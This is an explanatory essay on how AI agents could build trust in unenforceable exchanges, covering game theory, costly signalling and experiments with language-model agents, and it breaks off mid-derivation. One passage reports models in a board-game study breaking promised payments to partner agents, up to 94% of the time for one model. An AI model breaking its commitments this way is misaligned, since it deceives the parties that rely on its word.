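# Establishing trust between AI agents that cannot enforce agreements

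## Trust when no one can enforce a deal

When two parties could both gain from an exchange, each runs the risk that the other may take what it receives and give nothing back. People manage that risk with contracts, courts, deposits, repeat business and reputation. AI agents now face it too. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and continue. Firms already use agents to answer customers and negotiate freight rates. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect these agents to deal increasingly with the agents of other firms, including strangers.

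An agent that can't rely on a court or platform to enforce a deal needs to know more about its partner, because it has to judge whether the partner will keep its side. People in that position sometimes go first, delivering the goods without knowing what they will get in return. Researchers have used game theory and, recently, experiments to study whether this can work between AI agents and what a first move proves about the agent that makes it.

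### An exchange between strangers

Suppose one firm's agent is good at cleaning data, another firm's agent is good at translating manuals, and each has a job the other could do. Each agent starts with 1 unit to spend. Doing the job costs 1 unit, and the finished job is worth 2 units to the partner. The agents meet on the open internet, and no platform holds a deposit. They can't exchange the files simultaneously, and the data agent is ready sooner, so it must deliver first. If the translation agent then stops responding, the data agent has lost its unit, and the sum is too small for a lawsuit.

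The data agent has no *enforcer*, a third party such as a court, platform, mediator or escrow service that can punish a broken agreement or compensate for the loss. Reid and colleagues give reasons to expect this to be common. Once an action has crossed from one organisation to another, the organisation that took it cannot reverse it alone, and the remedies (goodwill, dispute procedures, the law) all work at human speed. On the open internet, no central party has the authority to set rules for everyone. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) lists a payment protocol and star ratings on Agentverse, a working marketplace, but no mechanism to enforce service agreements.

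Engineers are trying to build software that enforces deals between agents. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that nobody can take an agent to court, and proposes smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold the payment and release it when the worker submits a cryptographic proof of completion. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a similar escrow, which pays out once the agent proves that the goal has been met and refunds the money if the deadline comes first. The parties then no longer need to trust each other, but they do need to trust the proof checker, the surrounding software and its description of the world. Such a scheme largely removes the problem of trust where it suits the work, and it works best where a program can check the result. It is harder to prove that a translated manual reads well, and for a good deal of work agents would still have no way to enforce a deal.

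### Three small games

If both agents deliver, each ends with 2 units. If only one delivers, it ends with nothing and the other ends with 3. If neither delivers, each keeps its 1 unit. Each cell in the table lists the data agent's result first.

| | Translation agent delivers | Translation agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Data agent delivers** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Data agent withholds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

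This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, with the same payoffs as in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language-model agents. Whatever its partner does, an agent gets one unit more by withholding (3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it withholds). So both withhold, and each gets 1 unit when they could have had 2.

Now change one number. Suppose that taking the partner's work without repaying is worth only 1 to an agent.

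| | Translation agent delivers | Translation agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Data agent delivers** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Data agent withholds** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *stag hunt*, named after the story of two hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare each alone. Withholding is no longer always the best choice. Each agent does best by doing what it expects its partner to do, so the game can settle with both delivering or both withholding. Only doubt about the partner stands in the way of the good outcome, since an agent gains nothing by withholding from a partner that delivers.

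The numbers in these tables stand for everything an agent cares about, including more than the goods it receives. If an agent's training or instructions make it count a broken deal as a loss of 2, a cleaned dataset it gets by breaking a deal is worth 1 to it instead of 3, even though the files are the same. The agent will then rank the outcomes as in the stag hunt. Such an agent is a *cooperator*, which means it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner that cooperates. An *exploiter* has the opposite preference and ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma.

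In both tables the agents choose at the same time. In the *trust game* they choose in turn, which is closer to the case of the two firms. The first player can keep what it has, which leaves both players with 1, or hand over something of value. The second player sees what it has received and then either repays, which gives each player 2, or keeps everything, which leaves the first player with 0 and the second with 3. If the translation agent is an exploiter, it keeps everything, so a data agent that knows this does not deliver.

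### What each agent knows about the other

The data agent usually does not know this. Game theorists call the private facts that fix a player's preferences its *type*, and here an agent's type is either cooperator or exploiter. Each agent knows its own type but can only guess its partner's. An agent's *prior trust*, written t, is the probability it assigns to its partner being a cooperator before it sees any signal.

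An *unsecured first act* is delivering first with no way to recover the loss if the partner keeps the work. In the trust game above, it brings the data agent 2 units with probability t and nothing otherwise, an average of 2t, while staying out brings a certain 1. Delivering first therefore has the higher expected return only when t is above one half. At t = 0.4, the data agent can expect 0.8 from delivering, so it stays out. The waste is clearest when both agents are cooperators. Each would have reciprocated, but each gets 1 instead of 2 because exploiters elsewhere lower t.

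A *signal* is an act that the partner can observe and learn from. How much the partner learns depends on which agents send it, and that depends on who gains by sending it. An equilibrium is a pattern of play in which no agent can do better by changing only its own conduct. In a *separating equilibrium*, cooperators send the signal and exploiters do not, so the partner can raise its estimate of the probability that the other agent is a cooperator from 0.4 to 1 if it sees the signal, or lower it to 0 if it does not. In a *pooling equilibrium*, both types behave alike, so the partner learns nothing from the act and its estimate stays at 0.4.

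A signal of type is therefore useful only when agents are unsure of each other's types. If everyone knows that every agent is an exploiter, t is 0 and there is nothing to reveal. An agent that delivers first there gives its work away, since the receiver still prefers 3 to 2. A signal is also unnecessary if everyone knows that every agent is a cooperator. Between these extremes, it helps most when prior trust is too low for cooperators to risk delivering. When prior trust is above one half, they deliver anyway, and a signal only helps them avoid the occasional exploiter.

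### Why a promise is not enough

The translation agent could write that it will repay, but this message would be *cheap talk*, meaning that sending it neither lowers the sender's payoff nor binds anyone. Both a cooperator and an exploiter would send it. The exploiter would do so because a partner who believes the promise delivers, which gives the exploiter 3 instead of the 1 it would get if distrusted. Since both types make the promise, the data agent is back at 0.4. An act can tell the types apart only if its net effect on payoff differs between them, and writing a sentence takes nothing from either type.

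Two agents that both know they are in a stag hunt can use a message to settle on the good outcome, because the sender wants to do what it announced and the partner knows this. Exploiters in the population undermine this. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues note, withholding remains the best choice whatever anyone has said beforehand. They say the same holds when a trusted outsider recommends an action to each player, or when a leader visibly commits to an action before the others choose. The leader case applies directly to first acts, since a visible, irrevocable delivery gives a known exploiter no reason to repay. Going first can therefore work only through what the partner believes or what both expect to happen later.

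Language models vary widely in how reliably they keep promises to each other. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a board game in which two agents pay coloured chips to cross coloured squares, and each holds mostly the colour that the other needs. In one version, an agent could promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves and then fail to do so. Averaged over six models, 32% of the promised payments were not made. The figure was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B, but a partner could not have told from the promise alone which model was more likely to pay. Some agents may have failed to pay because they had run out of chips, and each model played only against a copy of itself.

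The same experiment gives a first idea of what an enforcer adds. When the agents could negotiate a contract over particular squares and a program carried it out, their joint score rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. On boards where neither agent could reach the goal alone, both reached it in 79% of games, up from 61%.

### Three reasons to expect repayment

People use "trust" to mean different things, and the data agent could have any of three reasons to expect its manual back.

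The translation agent may repay because an escrow service enforces the deal by holding its deposit, in which case an exploiter would repay as readily as a cooperator.

An agreement can also enforce itself if the two agents expect to meet again. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much an agent values the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Suppose the agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each stops cooperating for good once the other has cheated. Cooperating throughout is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). Cheating now brings 3 once and 1 in every later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation is worth at least as much as cheating when δ is one half or more. At δ = 0.8, cooperation is worth 10 and cheating is worth 7, so even an exploiter will cooperate, purely for the sake of its future payoffs.

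Reputation extends this from one partner to many, since an agent that cheats may later meet strangers who have heard about it. Both versions require the agent to remain recognisable. Reid and colleagues warn that without persistent identities, an agent can come back under a new name. Wyse and colleagues doubt that agents' reputations will be stable enough to support long-term reciprocity when anyone can start and stop agents at will.

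The remaining reason is that the translation agent is a cooperator by disposition and would honor the deal even with no escrow and no future dealings. This is the only one of the three reasons that concerns the agent's type, and it is the hardest to observe, because an enforcer or a long future makes both types act alike. A year of punctual deliveries under escrow could be due to the escrow alone. Evidence about a partner's disposition has to come from situations where it would have gained by cheating.

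### What enforcement is worth

*CoopEval* is the broadest measurement so far of how much the first two reasons matter to language-model agents. Tewolde and colleagues used four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player game of contributions to a common pot, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers undercut each other down to the lowest price. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning played the games. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels so that it could not recognise a famous game by name. Every model played every other, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

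In single-round games with no mechanism, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, though only about a fifth of the time in the common-pot game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it averaged 0.72 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when both defect, while its partners gained at its expense.

The researchers then added four mechanisms without changing the games. Two are forms of self-enforcement. Under repetition, the same partners kept meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under reputation, the partners changed every round, and each agent saw its new partner's recent record; a fuller version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. The other two mechanisms bring in an enforcer. Under mediation, an agent could let a third party decide for it according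 to a published plan, such as cooperating if every agent delegates and defecting otherwise. Under contracting, the agents could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did. The agents drafted the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

The overall score in the table averages the four dilemmas and runs from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The other columns give average points, which range from 4 (all defect) to 10 (all cooperate) in the trust game and go up to 5 in a stag hunt that the researchers ran as a check.

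| Mechanism | Overall score | Trust game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 4.56 | 3.67 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 6.55 | 4.89 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | 8.00 | 4.96 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 9.31 | 4.79 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 8.83 | 4.71 |
| Contracting | 0.80 | 8.67 | 4.33 |

Contracts recovered nearly four fifths of what was lost to defection, and the prospect of meeting again, with no outsider involved, recovered somewhat more than half. Theory alone would not have predicted this difference. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller form of reputation, mediation and contracting can all sustain full cooperation among selfish players, though repetition and reputation do so only if further rounds are likely enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, and the proof does not establish which of the two a given set of models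 will reach.

The researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, and this selection pushed the results further apart. Without a mechanism, the score fell to 0.02 as GPT-4o died out. With repetition, mediation or contracting, it rose to 0.99 or higher. An agent that always cooperated would not last long in the population without a mechanism, which is a reason to look for something better than unconditional cooperation.

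The ranking of the mechanisms also changes from game to game. Contracting leads overall but trails repetition in the trust game, where most models' contract proposals would have made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time. An enforcer can hold agents only to the terms they write. In the stag hunt, reputation ranks first and contracting last. One reading is that when agents have no temptation to cheat and only doubt each other, information about a partner helps more than a binding contract. With three runs for each combination of players, though, small gaps within a single game deserve little weight.

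Of the mechanisms tested, reputation comes closest to letting an agent prove itself by good conduct, so its weak results are discouraging. With reputation, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that it is harder for a model to base a decision on a partner's history than on the explicit terms of a contract, and cautions that the study tested particular versions of each mechanism. Agents might do better if they could agree on how to read a record.

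The score of 0.07 at the bottom of the scale does not prove that unsecured exchange between AI agents, such as those of the two firms, is hopeless. *CoopEval* instructed every model to maximise its own points, which came close to ordering each one to exploit the others, and prior trust in such a population should be near 0. Agents in the field serve owners who give them many different instructions. The trust game was also simultaneous, so the player who could repay had to choose without knowing whether the other had handed anything over. It therefore did not test what a model does after it sees an unsecured delivery arrive.

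## How a costly signal separates cooperators from imitators

A promise doesn't distinguish cooperators from exploiters because both gain by making it. The data agent needs to see an act that is worth performing for a cooperator but not for an exploiter. Let B be what an agent gains if its partner trusts it, and K the cost to the agent of performing the act. The act separates the two types when B is at least K for a cooperator and less than K for an exploiter. An observable act that meets these conditions is a *costly signal*. An exploiter that performs it anyway to gain trust is an *imitator*, and it loses more than it gains.

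In a single deal between strangers, an exploiter gains more from being trusted than a cooperator does. In the trust game between the two firms, if the data agent delivers, a translation agent that is a cooperator ends with 2 units instead of 1, a gain of 1. An exploiter ends with 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2. If the signal costs both types the same, the cooperator would accept a cost of up to 1 and the exploiter anything below 2, so any signal that a cooperator would send also attracts imitators. A signal can therefore work only if it costs the exploiter more than 2 and the cooperator no more than 1, or if trust brings the cooperator something beyond this one deal.

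### Education as a signal

The idea of costly signalling comes from economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer could learn anything from an applicant's education. Hiring is a gamble because the employer can't observe how productive an applicant will be, and a new worker may take months to show it. Spence chose the job market because applicants enter it too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Agents that meet only once can't build such a reputation either.

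In his numerical example, half-hearted and able workers produce 1 and 2 units, whatever they have studied. A given amount of education, y, costs the less productive worker y, in money and effort, and costs the more productive worker only y/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and pays accordingly. No one then has a reason to acquire any amount other than y* or nothing. With y* set at 1.5, the workers face these choices:

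| | Wage less cost without education | Wage less cost with education of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive worker | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| More productive worker | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 |

Only the more productive workers study, so the employer's belief proves correct and the employer keeps it for the next round of hiring. The same happens for any y* between 1 and 2. If y* is below 1, both groups study, and the employer soon finds that some graduates are worth only 1. If y* is above 2, nobody studies.

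Education adds nothing to output in this example, so raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the able workers more without giving the employer any new information. Spence also points out that signaling can leave everyone worse off than having no signal. If half the workers belong to each group and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With y* at 1.5, the able workers end up with 1.25 and the others with 1. A signal is therefore a poor bargain when the receiver would have taken the risk without it.

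A signal is evidence only of the trait that makes it easier to send. Spence notes that education may work as a signal for some jobs and not for others, because studying can be easier for people with one kind of ability but no easier for people with another. If quick learners find a degree easier to earn, the degree is evidence of quick learning, but it doesn't help an employer who wants an honest cashier.

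### Peacocks and handicaps

Biologists reached a similar idea by asking why peacocks have long, bright tail plumes. The plumes make a peacock easier for predators to see and may slow his escape, so natural selection ought to have removed them. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed that females favour the plumes because of the danger, an idea that became known as the *handicap principle*. A male that has survived with them has passed a test that a weaker male would have failed, so he cannot be bluffing. His burden is a disadvantage for the female too, but she can be surer of his quality.

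The idea that a signal's cost can keep it honest remained controversial until Grafen (1990) modelled it mathematically in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*. In the model, a male of hidden quality chooses how much to advertise, and a female estimates his quality from the advertising she sees. Grafen proved that in any stable arrangement where better males advertise more and every male benefits from a higher estimate, the signals are honest, advertising is costly, and a little more advertising costs a worse male more, relative to what he would gain from a higher estimate.

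In one of Grafen's examples, a male that advertises at level a survives with probability q to the power a, where q is his chance of survival at the minimum level, 1. Going from level 1 to level 2 cuts a strong male's chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.64, a loss of one fifth. The same increase cuts a weak male's chance from 0.2 to 0.04, a loss of four fifths.

Grafen's formula compares the extra cost of advertising with the extra benefit of being rated more highly. This ratio can differ between good and bad males because their costs differ, or because better males gain more from a high rating even when the cost is equal. Grafen's remark that the signal could not work if it cost good and bad males the same leaves out the second case. That case matters more for AI agents, which may well incur the same cost for the same act.

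### Does the cost make the signal honest?

A large sacrifice doesn't by itself prove sincerity, although people often take the peacock's tail to show that it does. In Spence's example, education raises a worker's wage by 1. If it cost both groups of workers the same, both would buy it whenever the price was below 1, and neither would if the price were higher. Raising the price would change how much workers wasted on education, but it would never help the employer tell the groups apart.

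Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists made this mistake on a large scale by conflating two ideas. The first is that signals are reliable because they are wasteful. The second, which Zahavi proposed in 1977, is that each male adjusts his display to his condition, because the same display costs a healthy male less. This adjustment requires no waste, and selection should favour males that advertise at the lowest cost they can. On Penn and Számadó's reading, Grafen modelled this adjustment, in a form virtually identical to Spence's model, and biologists then took his proof as support for the value of waste. The paper concludes that the cost an honest sender actually incurs is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, and that differences in benefits can keep signals honest just as differences in costs can.

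Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, supplied a general proof. Take a chick begging for food. Let z be the amount it asks for, and ẑ the amount its parent would choose to give if the parent knew the chick's true condition. Begging is honest and stable if the chick does best by asking for exactly ẑ. In the simpler version of the model, where costs and benefits add up, the chick's fitness near that point then comes to

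fitness = B(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)²

where B(ẑ) is the value of the food, ε is any positive number, and D is what sending the honest signal adds to or takes from the chick's fitness. Asking for too much lowers fitness through the last term. D stays the same whatever the chick asks for, so it has no bearing on whether exaggeration pays. It can be negative, which is the costly signal of the textbooks, but it can also be zero or positive. Honest signals that cost nothing also exist in models where costs and benefits multiply. The chick stays honest because of what it would lose by cheating, which an honest chick never pays.

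*Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* describes a simulation of bacteria in which cooperating cells emitted a baseline signal without penalty, while cells that imitated cooperators incurred a penalty for producing it. Imitators could arise by mutation at any time, but they appeared only where the penalties for signalling and responding were both very small, and even there they stayed extremely rare.

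Számadó and colleagues trace the older result to earlier models, which assumed that a stronger signal always costs more and that the lowest-quality sender sends no signal and bears no cost. Together, these assumptions rule out cost-free honest signals before the analysis begins. The researchers add that the peacock is a poor example of a costly signal, since studies have found that the train does not hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster.

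Defenders of the handicap principle have some good replies. Zahavi later described a reliable signal, in a passage that Penn and Számadó quote, as "being more costly to a cheater than to an honest individual". On that reading, the principle has been about a difference between cheaters and honest individuals for most of its history, if not from the start. The two assumptions about cost are also reasonable in many settings, since a louder call usually takes more energy and a sender with nothing to show can usually stay silent at no cost.

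A further reply depends on what "cost" means, as a model of animal contests by Magnus Enquist shows. In the model, two animals want the same food, and each first gives one of two signals, neither of which takes any effort. Strong animals give one and weak animals the other. A weak animal that gave the strong signal would scare off other weak ones, but it would also end up fighting strong ones, so it does better to be honest. Penn and Számadó cite this as a case of honest signals that cost nothing. Grafen had classed the same signals as costly because they have costly consequences, which are worse for a weak animal that claims to be strong. Both sides agree about how the model works, so their disagreement is about the definition of cost.

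Penn, Számadó and their colleagues seem right on the point that affects the data agent, which is that the size of a partner's sacrifice is weak evidence by itself. It is more useful to ask what an exploiter would have lost by the same act and what it could have gained. The contest model also shows why signals that require no sacrifice won't help much here. A weak animal has a reason not to pass as strong, because a strong rival will then fight it. An exploiter has no such reason to be honest, since it wants to be trusted, just as a cooperator does.

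Signals can also be partly honest, carrying some information without being fully reliable. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated evolution in a game that allowed both this pattern and fully honest costly signals. The populations were far more likely to reach the partly honest pattern. A partly honest signal could be enough for the data agent. If it raised the agent's estimate from 0.4 to 0.7 instead of to 1, delivering would still have the higher expected return.

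### Signalling an intention

Cooperativeness is harder to signal than strength. A weak peacock can't grow strong muscles for a display, but cooperativeness depends on what an agent intends, and an exploiter can generally do whatever a cooperator does. *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* raises this problem for religious rituals, which many researchers regard as costly signals of commitment to a group. A free-rider can take part in the ritual and then live off the others' generosity. The signal should therefore stop working, yet groups with demanding rituals do seem to bring cooperative people together.

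Researchers have offered two answers, one for each side of the condition, cost and benefit. The anthropologist Richard Sosis suggested that committed members estimate the cost of a ritual as lower than outsiders do. If so, members and outsiders face different costs for the same ceremony, because the cost that affects their decision is the one they perceive. According to the review *Explaining costly religious practices*, the other answer appears in work on Israeli kibbutzim by Sosis and Bradley Ruffle, who assumed that everyone bears the same cost but that people differ in what they gain. They found that synagogue attendance in religious kibbutzim was associated with more restraint in a game about a shared resource. The review points out that they did not test the assumption about gains separately.

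### An upfront cost that only patient agents recover

Future cooperation could be one source of such a difference in gains. In *Cooperation investments*, Lie-Panis and Hilbe model people who learn a language or train for a role before anyone has agreed to work with them. This effort is visible to others and makes later cooperation easier.

An *actor* meets a long series of *choosers*, each once. A chooser who trusts the actor loses γ, and the actor gains b. The actor can then reciprocate, in which case it loses c and the chooser gains β, or it can cheat. Later choosers see what the actor did the last time someone trusted it, and they refuse to trust it if it cheated. All actors face the same payoffs in each round and differ only in patience. A share p of them have a high discount factor, δ_F, and the rest have a low one, δ_P. The share p represents prior trust.

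An actor that repays now secures the next chooser's trust, which is worth δb today, where δ is the actor's discount factor and b is the benefit of being trusted. The actor therefore repays only if c, the payoff it gives up by repaying, is no more than δb. In the main example, b is 1, c is 0.9, and δ is 0.75 for patient actors and 0.25 for impatient ones. Since c exceeds δb for both types, every actor cheats and no chooser trusts.

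Now let the actor make an investment before the first meeting. It pays k once, and this lowers its cost of repaying from 0.9 to 0.5 for good. Repaying is now worthwhile for a patient actor (0.5 is less than 0.75) and still not for an impatient one (0.5 is more than 0.25). If choosers can see who has invested, and trust only those actors, the investment is worth the following to each type:

- A patient actor repays and keeps b − c = 0.5 in every round. The first round comes one step after the investment, so the stream is worth 0.5 × (0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 1.5.
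- An impatient actor cheats the first chooser and no one trusts it again. It gains 1, one step later, which is worth 0.25 to it at the time of investing.

Any k above 0.25 and up to 1.5 therefore separates them. In general, honest signalling requires

δ_P b < k ≤ δ_F (b − c_L) / (1 − δ_F) and γ ≤ β

where c_L is the lowered cost of repaying. If k is no more than δ_P b, both types invest, and cooperation then also requires γ ≤ pβ.

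| Upfront cost k | Patient actor | Impatient actor | What the investment tells a chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | Invests and repays | Invests and cheats | Nothing |
| Above 0.25, up to 1.5 | Invests and repays | Does not invest | The actor's type |
| Above 1.5 | Does not invest | Does not invest | Nothing |

The signal has the same cost, k, for both types, so only the difference in what they gain from being trusted separates them. In the single deal between the two firms, the exploiter had more to gain from trust. Over a long series of deals, the cooperator has more to gain, because it keeps its partners and collects many small gains, while an impatient cheat collects one larger gain and then nothing more.

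Without an informative signal, the condition on γ is the data agent's earlier rule that prior trust must be at least one half. With honest signalling, p no longer matters, and a chooser gains by trusting an investor whenever the repayment is worth more than the delivery. As a result, raising the signal's cost can leave both choosers and patient actors better off. Take β = 1 and p = 0.5, as in the example, and let trusting cost 0.75. If k is 0.2, everyone invests, the average actor is too risky to trust, and there is no cooperation. If k is 0.3, the impatient actors stop investing and cooperation becomes possible.

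The investment lowers the cost of repaying and also carries information. To separate these effects, Lie-Panis and Hilbe solve the model again with the investment hidden. A patient actor will then invest at most 0.75 instead of 1.5. The difference is the value of cheating the first chooser, because an actor that skips a hidden investment still receives trust once. Spending that does not make repaying easier can carry information too. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* analyses a related model in which people contribute to a group project before others decide whether to trust them. The project's benefit appears in none of the conditions for trust, so a contribution that helped nobody could signal patience equally well. In principle, the upfront cost could be burned compute or an unsecured first delivery, provided that choosers see it and that the two types differ in what they expect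 to gain.

Lie-Panis and Hilbe's mathematical supplement, *Investing in cooperation*, also allows any distribution of patience, measured by actors' discount factors, rather than only two levels. With a bell-shaped distribution around 0.5, only about 3.4% of actors are patient enough to repay at the original cost of 0.9, so choosers will trust only if the cost of trusting is close to zero. A costly, visible investment selects the most patient actors, and choosers can rely on them however rare they are.

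### Where the simulations fall short

The equations show which patterns would last once everyone followed them. To see whether a population would reach those patterns, Lie-Panis and Hilbe simulated 50 actors and 50 choosers who tended to copy whoever was earning more and occasionally tried something at random. They ran the simulation 100 times, for ten million steps each, and averaged the results.

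With k at 0.375 and a trust cost of 0.25, well inside the range for honest signalling, cooperation arose but stayed moderate, at a lower level than in the simulations where choosers could not see the investment at all. With k at 1.375 and a trust cost of 0.75, still inside the range, patient actors and choosers cooperated only at low rates. As either cost rose further, cooperation disappeared before that cost reached the limit given by the equations.

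Part of the explanation may be that distrust is also stable. If no chooser ever trusts, no actor has a reason to invest or repay, whatever the value of k. Choosers also have more to learn when they can see investments, because they have 64 possible rules for whom to trust instead of 8. A patient actor that pays a high k before choosers have learned to reward it loses the money. New populations of AI agents would start from a similar position, unless their developers built in a shared understanding of what the signal means. The figures of 0.25 and 1.5 are therefore better read as outer limits than as a forecast.

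In this model, a patient actor repays because it wants the next chooser's trust, and it would cheat if the series were about to end or if nobody could see its record. In the terms used for the two firms, the investment shows that an agent has a reason to keep a self-enforcing agreement, but not that it is cooperative by disposition. That is enough for many purposes, provided the agent will have future interactions in which others can see its record. An impatient cheat would at least not benefit from returning under a new name, because it would have to invest k again each time for a gain worth 0.25.

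### What people do with costly signals

People don't solve these equations before they act, and experiments suggest that a signal's price is less closely linked to its reliability than the idea of a sacrifice implies. *Intuitive and deliberative processes underlying commitment signaling for cooperative assortment* (Lang, Ružičková and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,223 participants. They played a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pool that benefits the whole group, and they could send signals of commitment at various prices. Some had to decide about the signal quickly, and others had to wait first.

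Under time pressure, the signal separated cooperators from selfish players only when it was expensive, and even then it did not consistently predict how much the senders later cooperated. When players had time to think, cooperators chose the cheap signal more often than selfish players did and contributed more to the pool. LEVYNA, the research group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic that ran the experiments, says in its summary that these cheap signals predicted later cooperation more reliably than the expensive ones.

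An earlier project from the same research group supports the same conclusion. Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki's *The role of costly commitment signals in assorting cooperators during intergroup conflict* reports four studies with 1,440 Americans in which groups competed for resources. Signals brought cooperative players together, and the groups they formed would have won most of their clashes with other groups. Cheap signals sorted people better than expensive ones, which the researchers describe as contrary to costly signalling theory.

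Cooperators' choice of the cheap signal contradicts the view that a bigger sacrifice is better evidence. It may not contradict Spence or Lie-Panis and Hilbe, who hold that a signal works within a range of prices and that raising the price within that range adds no information. Near the upper limit, a higher price drives cooperators away. Cooperators who have time to think might pick the cheapest signal that still sets them apart from selfish players. It is harder to explain why selfish players left the cheap signal to others, since a free-rider in a generous group normally earns more than the contributors. Either they failed to see the opportunity or they valued joining such a group less than the money alone would suggest.

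The four studies included a comparison in which researchers assigned players to send the signal instead of letting them choose. The sorting effect did not appear, which suggests that signalling reflects an intention to cooperate and does not create one. An AI agent's owner can similarly instruct the agent to send whatever costly signal partners look for, whether or not it is to cooperate once they have delivered.

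## When an unsecured first act is credible

Cooperation is harder to fake than a signal that any agent can buy, because an exploiter that cooperates gives up what it would gain by cheating. Suppose the data agent and the translation agent split their exchange into two jobs, and each must commit to the first before seeing any work from the other. Delivering the first job is then an unsecured first act for both. An exploiter will do a tiny first job and cheat on the second, while even a cooperator may not risk a huge one. There may be a size in between at which cooperators will do the first job and exploiters will not.

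Political scientists have studied this problem for states, which have no world government to enforce their promises. In the *security dilemma*, a state that arms for its own safety makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm in reply, and two states that both wanted peace can end up in an arms race. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) modelled how such states might reassure each other through acts that require some sacrifice, and used the model to discuss Mikhail Gorbachev's policy towards the West at the end of the Cold War. In the model, trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

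### Two rounds and two types

The model, which Kydd developed further in the 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, has two players who each choose, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect in each of two rounds. Each player is a cooperator or an exploiter and has prior trust t in its partner. Between the rounds, each sees what the other did. The first round's payoffs equal the second round's multiplied by α, the stakes ratio.

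Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model in a laboratory with these second-round payoffs, in dollars:

| Outcome for the player | Cooperator | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 0.67 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 0.67 | 1 |
| Both defect | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 0 |

The two columns differ only in the order of the top two numbers. Against a partner that defects, either type gets 0 by cooperating and 0.33 by defecting, so both run the same risk. Against a partner that cooperates, a cooperator gains 0.33 by cooperating too, while an exploiter loses 0.33. A cooperative first move can therefore be informative, because an exploiter does worse by making it even when its partner cooperates.

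### Deriving the window

Suppose the types separate, so that cooperators cooperate in the first round and exploiters defect. In the second round, a cooperator cooperates only if both players cooperated in the first, and an exploiter always defects because there is no third round in which the other player could respond. This pattern is an equilibrium if neither type would do better by making the other type's first move. The calculations below treat 0.33 and 0.67 as exact thirds.

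An exploiter that cooperates first loses α/3 in the first round, whoever its partner is. With probability t the partner is a cooperator, which will now trust it. The exploiter can then cheat in the second round and get 1 instead of 1/3, a gain of 2/3. If the partner is another exploiter, the good behaviour has bought nothing. On average, then, the imitation costs α/3 and brings in 2t/3, and the exploiter stays out if

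α/3 ≥ 2t/3, which simplifies to **α ≥ 2t**

A cooperator that cooperates first loses α/3 if its partner turns out to be an exploiter and gains α/3 if it turns out to be a cooperator. The average cost is α(1 − t)/3 − αt/3, or α(1 − 2t)/3. In the second round, the trust it has earned brings 1 instead of 1/3 if the partner is a cooperator, and nothing otherwise, which again averages 2t/3. The cooperator goes in if

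α(1 − 2t)/3 ≤ 2t/3, which simplifies to **α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)**

for t below one half. From one half upwards, the first move costs a cooperator nothing on average, and no stake is too high for it.

In these calculations, trust is worth 2t/3 to both types, and they differ only in how much they give up to earn it. In Lie-Panis and Hilbe's model of upfront investment, everyone gives up the same amount, but patient actors gain more from being trusted.

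The totals for t = 1/3 and α = 1, where both rounds matter equally, show the two conditions at work:

| | Cooperates first | Defects first |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's expected total | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Exploiter's expected total | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Each type would lose 0.11 by copying the other's move, so neither does. A player that sees its partner cooperate in the first round can therefore be sure of its partner's type.

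The range of α between the two limits is the separating window. It moves and changes width with prior trust.

| Prior trust t | Exploiters stay out from α = | Cooperators go in up to α = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
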